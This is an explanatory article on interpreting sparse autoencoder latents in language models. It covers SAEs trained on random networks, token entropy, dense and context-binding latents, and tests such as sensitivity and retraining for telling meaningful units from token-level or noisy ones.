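A latent wrongly labelled "backtracking" may still respond to something definite, such as the word "wait". Other units may respond to nothing a person would recognise, and a token rule fails on those just as it does on abstract units. Studying an untrained network is one way to see what such units look like. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, although their main aim was to test how researchers score SAEs.

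### SAEs on random networks

They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Before training | random | random |
| Re-randomised | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, likewise |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the trained mean and variance | trained |
| Noise control | trained | a new random vector at every occurrence |

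In the first four versions, each token always enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random. In the noise control, a token's vector changes each time it appears, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text.

For each SAE, a language model used the strongest examples of 100 randomly chosen latents to explain each one. It then judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent fires on marked tokens in a set of texts. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUC for the random versions was close to that for the trained model, while the AUC for the noise control was near 0.5, the level of guessing. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

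Random networks score well because their latents tend to respond to one token or a few. In Pythia-6.9B before training, a latent in layer 12 fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. A short calculation shows how random layers can preserve such a latent. Suppose the vector at some position is

x = Dz

where z has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

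Wx = (WD)z

The code z is unchanged and only the directions differ, so an SAE can still recover the token. Real transformers also have attention and nonlinear parts, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this argument explains. In toy experiments, they found signs that random feed-forward networks can even make their input easier to encode sparsely.

A token table would describe the "trainers" latent almost perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that training produced a unit. Rules that need a particular combination of words may be better evidence, but this experiment did not test them. The result may not hold for other data. On chess and Othello, SAEs for untrained models had far lower coverage scores for board positions than SAEs for trained ones.

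The written explanations often made these latents sound more abstract than they were. A latent in layer 24 of a randomised model fires on "tasks", but its explanation begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". The test hardly penalises the broader description, because a randomly chosen token is rarely a synonym for "tasks". Another latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority.

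### How activation spreads over tokens

To find a measure that does separate the versions, Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens each latent fires on. If q(v) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

H = −Σ q(v) log₂ q(v)

With base-2 logarithms, token entropy H is in bits. It is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and 4 for one that fires equally on 16. The nonlocality measure applied to supposed reasoning latents has the same form, but it describes which earlier positions influence a latent rather than where the latent fires.

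Entropy rises with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it is mostly lower and doesn't rise in the same way. It is high throughout the noise control, where latents can't fire preferentially on any token because the network can't identify tokens. A local rule would fail on these latents, and they fire on a wide variety of words, as one would expect of abstract latents, so neither observation is evidence of meaning.

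Combining entropy with the explanation score is more useful. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, the more tokens a latent fires on, the lower its explanation scores. Only the trained model has latents that fire on many tokens and still match their explanations. The trained model also has some latents that look like noise. One in layer 12 fires on pieces of "in JDK6" and of a file path, and its explanation is a long list of punctuation marks and grammatical words.

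Heap and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. A unit that fires on any of 500 equally common first names has an entropy of 9 bits but needs no context. The neuron for "return" in Go code has an entropy near zero, although its firing depends on the kind of document.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

An SAE can also produce describable latents without learning much itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They set either the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, to random values and froze it. In a third version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

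The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The editing test replaces some latents' values at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo", and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The first column is for one type of SAE with 160 active latents, and the second is for another type at several sparsity levels.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
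|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs. On these two tests, the only baseline that does is the one whose decoder could move but had to stay near its random start, and that restriction was loose. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could align a decoder direction with another direction far more closely than chance would. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire. This makes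 it less surprising that explanations of this baseline's latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

The frozen encoder matters most for token rules because it fixes each latent's firing pattern, apart from a threshold, before training starts. Explanations for about 30 percent of these latents scored above 0.7 on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, where guessing would score 0.5. A random direction through a trained model's vectors therefore often picks out texts with something in common. A description of such a latent can be accurate even though the direction has no special role in the model.

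They also built artificial data from known directions. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. One recovered 43 percent of the true directions, and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common. Many of the remaining latents probably matched no single true direction. If SAEs for language models contain latents like that, a rule could fail on them because the SAE combined several things that the model represents separately.

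### Units that do several things

A token rule can still reproduce some of these combinations. Foote and colleagues show a polysemantic neuron whose graph has three unconnected parts. One matches variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", another the English "a fun, over the top", and the third the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". (The Dutch and Swedish phrases both sound like parliamentary speech, so they may have a common source in the training data.) A trie handles this neuron easily because it lists alternatives that need not have anything in common.

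A unit that responds to unrelated tokens is harder to describe in a written explanation than in a token table, because the explanation has to cover unrelated things at once. For a layer 0 latent in trained Pythia-6.9B, a table would need only two entries, while the explainer wrote one clause about the word "security" and another about "oz", which it took to mean ounces.

Mixing becomes a problem for token rules when a unit has many behaviours and the rule is built from few examples. If one example is enough to learn a behaviour, ten random examples from a unit with three equally common behaviours cover 98 percent of its firings on average. With 30 equally common behaviours, they cover only 29 percent. A rule also does poorly if it cannot reproduce one of the behaviours. In that case, grouping the examples and scoring each group separately would show which part of the unit's behaviour the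 rule gets right.

It is harder to tell what is wrong with one SAE latent from OpenAI's study of GPT-2 small, on which N2G had a precision of only 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The texts on which the latent fires include a meal plan with the time "06h30", the dates "04Jul65 to 01Aug65", timestamps from a chat log, and page numbers such as 00260076. In all of them, digits run together with letters, punctuation or other digits. The same is true of many places where N2G wrongly predicted a firing, such as web addresses with keys like "248858886|000101". The description "digits inside a code" would therefore cover both the real firings and most of these false positives.

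The examples thus share a form but show no sign of an abstract meaning. The latent may respond to a narrower kind of code that nobody has identified. Exact tokens would then describe it poorly, because GPT-2's vocabulary has hundreds of tokens made only of digits. Or the latent may fire weakly and more or less at random on text of this kind. Testing it on thousands of invented dates, times and page numbers would help distinguish the two explanations, because a narrow category should produce consistent differences between formats, while noise should not.

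### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents fire so often that researchers suspected a fault in SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. F1 is a poor measure of how well a rule describes such latents. If a latent is active on 40 percent of tokens, a rule that predicts it will fire on every token has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.57. That is higher than N2G's average for the last layer of the six-layer model, even though the rule gives no information about which tokens activate the latent.

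To test whether dense latents are an artefact, researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations. They then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned far fewer dense latents than the original. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, although this test can't show whether it has a meaning.

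Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a single scale. A rule fitted to one latent describes only half of the scale, and a rule for the difference between the two might be simpler.

The researchers sorted some of the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
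| Context-binding | a theme of the current text | over 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of the encoder vector lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
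| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Several dense latents have short descriptions that a local token rule can't express. One latent for paragraph position doesn't respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs. Twenty-one of the dense latents at layer 25 promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter, such as R. They are easy to describe by their effect, even if no list of preceding words predicts when they activate.

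Nullspace latents make up 40 percent of the dense latents at that layer. They are hard to interpret from the text, and the tokens they promote form no pattern. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, mostly through the final normalisation step, as with entropy neurons. Ablating some of the others hardly changed the entropy.

The meaningful-word latents are a less certain success. Knowing whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts many of them with an AUC of about 0.8, but a yes-or-no predictor can reach that score while making many errors. Suppose a latent is active on 15 percent of tokens and half of all tokens are meaningful words. The AUC would be about 0.8 even if the latent fired on just 30 percent of meaningful words and on no other tokens. The researchers also arrived at this broad category after narrower ones, such as verbs, had predicted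 the latents poorly.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents, one of the six classes, fire on long stretches of text. The theme of those stretches is clear within a document but differs between documents. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 is active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, on the search for a buyer. In another, the two seem to follow healthcare and a press conference, respectively. The researchers suggest that the pair works like a register, recording the currently active theme without having a fixed meaning of its own.

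They tested this by having Gemma 2 2B continue a text of at least 400 tokens, once normally and once steered towards each latent of a pair. A judge model compared each continuation with passages from the same text on which one or the other latent had been active. When steering changed the judge's verdict, the change was in the expected direction 76.5 percent of the time for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5 percent for one in layer 13. If steering had no systematic effect, the figure should be about 50 percent.

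For the pairs that did best, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 percent of cases. When it compared the same kind of continuation with passages from other texts, it could not decide in 53 to 80 percent. This fits the idea of a register, but it would probably also happen if the latents had a fixed meaning that is hard to see. For example, if one latent marked background information and the other marked recent events, steering towards the first would add background to the casino story, and a judge would see little resemblance between that and the background of a story about healthcare.

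The researchers say they can't rule out a general property of this kind. They also expect explanations based on a single text to be too specific for any latent. For latent 7541, examples from one text produced the explanation "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", while examples from several texts produced vague phrases about being in control or advancing.

A token rule might work for such a latent if it were fitted and tested on different parts of the same document. For example, a rule fitted to the first half of the casino story could give weight to words about casinos and then predict the latent's activations in the second half. A much higher score there than on other documents would be a sign of context-binding, though a latent for a broad topic would show a smaller gap of the same kind.

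Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any of the six classes. The researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several rarer features. In other cases, the SAE may have combined two real signals, such as the distance from the last full stop and the distance from the last paragraph break. A rule for either signal alone would then fit only moderately well.

### A census of latents

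None of this shows how common each kind of unit is. Wang and colleagues, who trained SAEs on averaged passages, come closest to an answer. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each of their dictionaries for Qwen3.5-9B. A judge model saw ten texts from different documents on which a latent was strongly active, and assigned it to one of three levels:

- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten texts.
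- Level 1: a single surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, explains at least eight.
- Level 2: a shared meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six, and no surface rule is sufficient.

In a standard token-level SAE, 17.2 percent of latents reached level 2, about the same as in a Temporal SAE (16.8 percent). The share was 34.8 percent in an SAE trained on passage averages, and 29.5 to 34.4 percent in three SAEs that also had to predict a neighbouring passage. The sampling margin of error is 2 to 3 percentage points.

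By this standard, about five in six latents in the standard SAE have either a surface rule or no rule. A local token rule should succeed on most of the first group and fail on the second. The published percentages cover only level 2, so they don't show how often rule failure coincides with meaning. If half of those five in six had no rule, they would outnumber latents with a concept by more than two to one, but if only a tenth had no rule, latents with a concept would be twice as common as those without a rule.

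Level 0 also combines very different units. If the three-language neuron's examples were evenly divided among the languages, no single rule would cover six of them, and the neuron would count as having no reusable rule even though its token graph is clean. Level 0 would probably also include a context-binding latent, because its ten texts come from different documents, and an alphabet latent, because its texts share only the next letter. Some latents fit none of the levels, since a surface rule that covers seven texts covers too many for level 0 and too few for level 1.

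The judge saw only texts on which the latent was active, so it could not check precision. A latent that fires on "return" only in Go code might count as a surface latent because the same word appears in all ten texts. The census is therefore more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating what share of latents has a meaning.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Several tests can help to determine why a rule failed. The table shows what one would expect for five kinds of unit.

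| Unit | Token rule | Written explanation | New text similar to its examples | SAE retrained from a new random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trainers" in an untrained network | fits | fits | fires | probably returns |
| Any first name | misses many names | fits | fires | may split into several latents |
| Three unrelated phrases | fits | fits poorly | fires | may split into three |
| Theme of the current text | fails | fits one text only | fires only within that text | returns, if it is like other dense latents |
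| Noise | fails | fails | seldom fires | returns only by chance |

A written explanation that scores well on fresh text rules out pure noise, as the noise control's near-chance scores indicate. The unit could still be a single-token latent, unless it also fires on many different tokens. Adding near misses would make the test stricter. For the "tasks" latent, these could include passages about duties and jobs that never use the word. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the unit may be a mixture or the explainer may have missed the pattern.

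In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid that last problem by leaving out the explanation. They show a language model 15 short passages on which a latent fires and ask it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had explanations that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

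Chance may account for some of the 82 latents that fired on five or fewer of the ten new passages. A latent that fires on 80 percent of similar texts would do this about 3 percent of the time, which would be 44 out of 1,347. Chance can't explain the 23 that fired on two or fewer, since the same latent would do that less than once in 10,000 tries. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain the failures either. People rated 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for real examples.

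Low sensitivity shows that a latent responds to something narrower than its examples suggest, but it does not show that the latent is noise. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause, in which a latent for mathematics does not fire on algebra because a more specific latent fires instead. High sensitivity rules out noise but not a token rule, since the new passages may repeat the word that triggers the latent. The test also excludes most latents that depend on distant context, because it keeps a latent only if it still fires on at least 90 percent of its own examples after they are cut to ten tokens on either side. This filter and a required minimum number of examples together removed 79 percent of latents in the largest SAEs.

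Retraining the SAE from a different random start checks whether a latent is an accident of one training run. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random start as a known weakness of SAEs, which means many latents may not reappear. A latent that doesn't reappear could still be real, since most of the SAEs trained on their artificial data found only the most common directions. A latent that does reappear may not come from the language model's training, because "trainers" would be just as easy to find twice in the same random network. Retraining the language model as well is a stricter test, and only 1 to 5 percent of neurons passed it in the comparison of five GPT-2 models.

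If a rule failed because it used exact tokens, a rule over categories should do better. Foote and colleagues suggest using the tokens' embeddings, so that a graph built from a few first names could also match names missing from its examples. Success on new text would show that the unit is less mysterious than its low F1 implied. But with enough categories to choose from, one will fit almost any sample by luck, so the final score must come from text that wasn't used to choose the category. If the category rule fails too, it may still lack the right input, as trees did for some Othello latents.

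Ablation and steering instead test whether a unit affects the model's output. They can reveal a role that no input rule would suggest, such as the nullspace pair's effect on the model's confidence. These tests need random directions of the same size as controls, because forcing almost any direction high enough changes the output. Even a clear effect doesn't show that the SAE has found one of the model's own units, since an SAE with a frozen random decoder reached about four fifths of the fully trained SAE's editing score. A meaningful unit may also show no effect if other units carry the same information.
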